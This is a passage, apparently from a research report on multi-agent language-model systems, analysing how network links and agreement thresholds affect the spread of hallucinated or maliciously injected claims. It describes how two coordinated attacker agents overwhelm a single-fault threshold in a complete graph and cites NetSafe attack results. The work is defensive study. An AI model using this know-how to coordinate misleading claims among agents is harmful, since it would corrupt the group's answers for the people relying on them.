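| 5 | 22.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% (f = 2) |
| 7 | 30.2% | 4.4% | 0.02% (f = 3) |

If an agent accepts a claim from a single neighbour, each added link makes the agent easier to mislead. Requiring two neighbours to make the same claim lowers the risk a lot, but the risk still grows with the number of links. If the number of neighbours required rises as the agent reads more of them, added links make the agent harder to mislead.

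The sources have to be independent. If agent 1 hallucinates a claim and agents 2 and 3 repeat it after hearing it once, agent 4 hears it from two neighbours, but both reports come from the same mistake. A program that records where each claim came from can count them as one source. As before, f has to include both agents that make the same mistake separately and agents taken over by malicious messages. Removing links doesn't correct an error that agents share. Li and colleagues describe a pruned group that stayed wrong because the remaining agents all made the same mistake.

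Extra links do harm again when more than f agents state the same false claim. With f = 1 and two attackers who agree, every honest agent in a complete graph reads both and adopts their claim at once. In a ring, only an agent with an attacker on each side adopts it at first. The agents in *NetSafe* followed no such rule, but their results had a similar pattern. Adding a second attacker lowered accuracy on the true-or-false statements by 22 points in the complete graph and by 3 in the chain.

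The threshold also blocks a correct answer that only one agent has found. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, giving one agent the right answer sometimes corrected the whole group, which couldn't happen if every agent waited for a second source before accepting an answer. If a program can check answers, it can let through a single-source claim that passes. Otherwise, the designer must either block some correct answers from single agents or let some of their errors spread.
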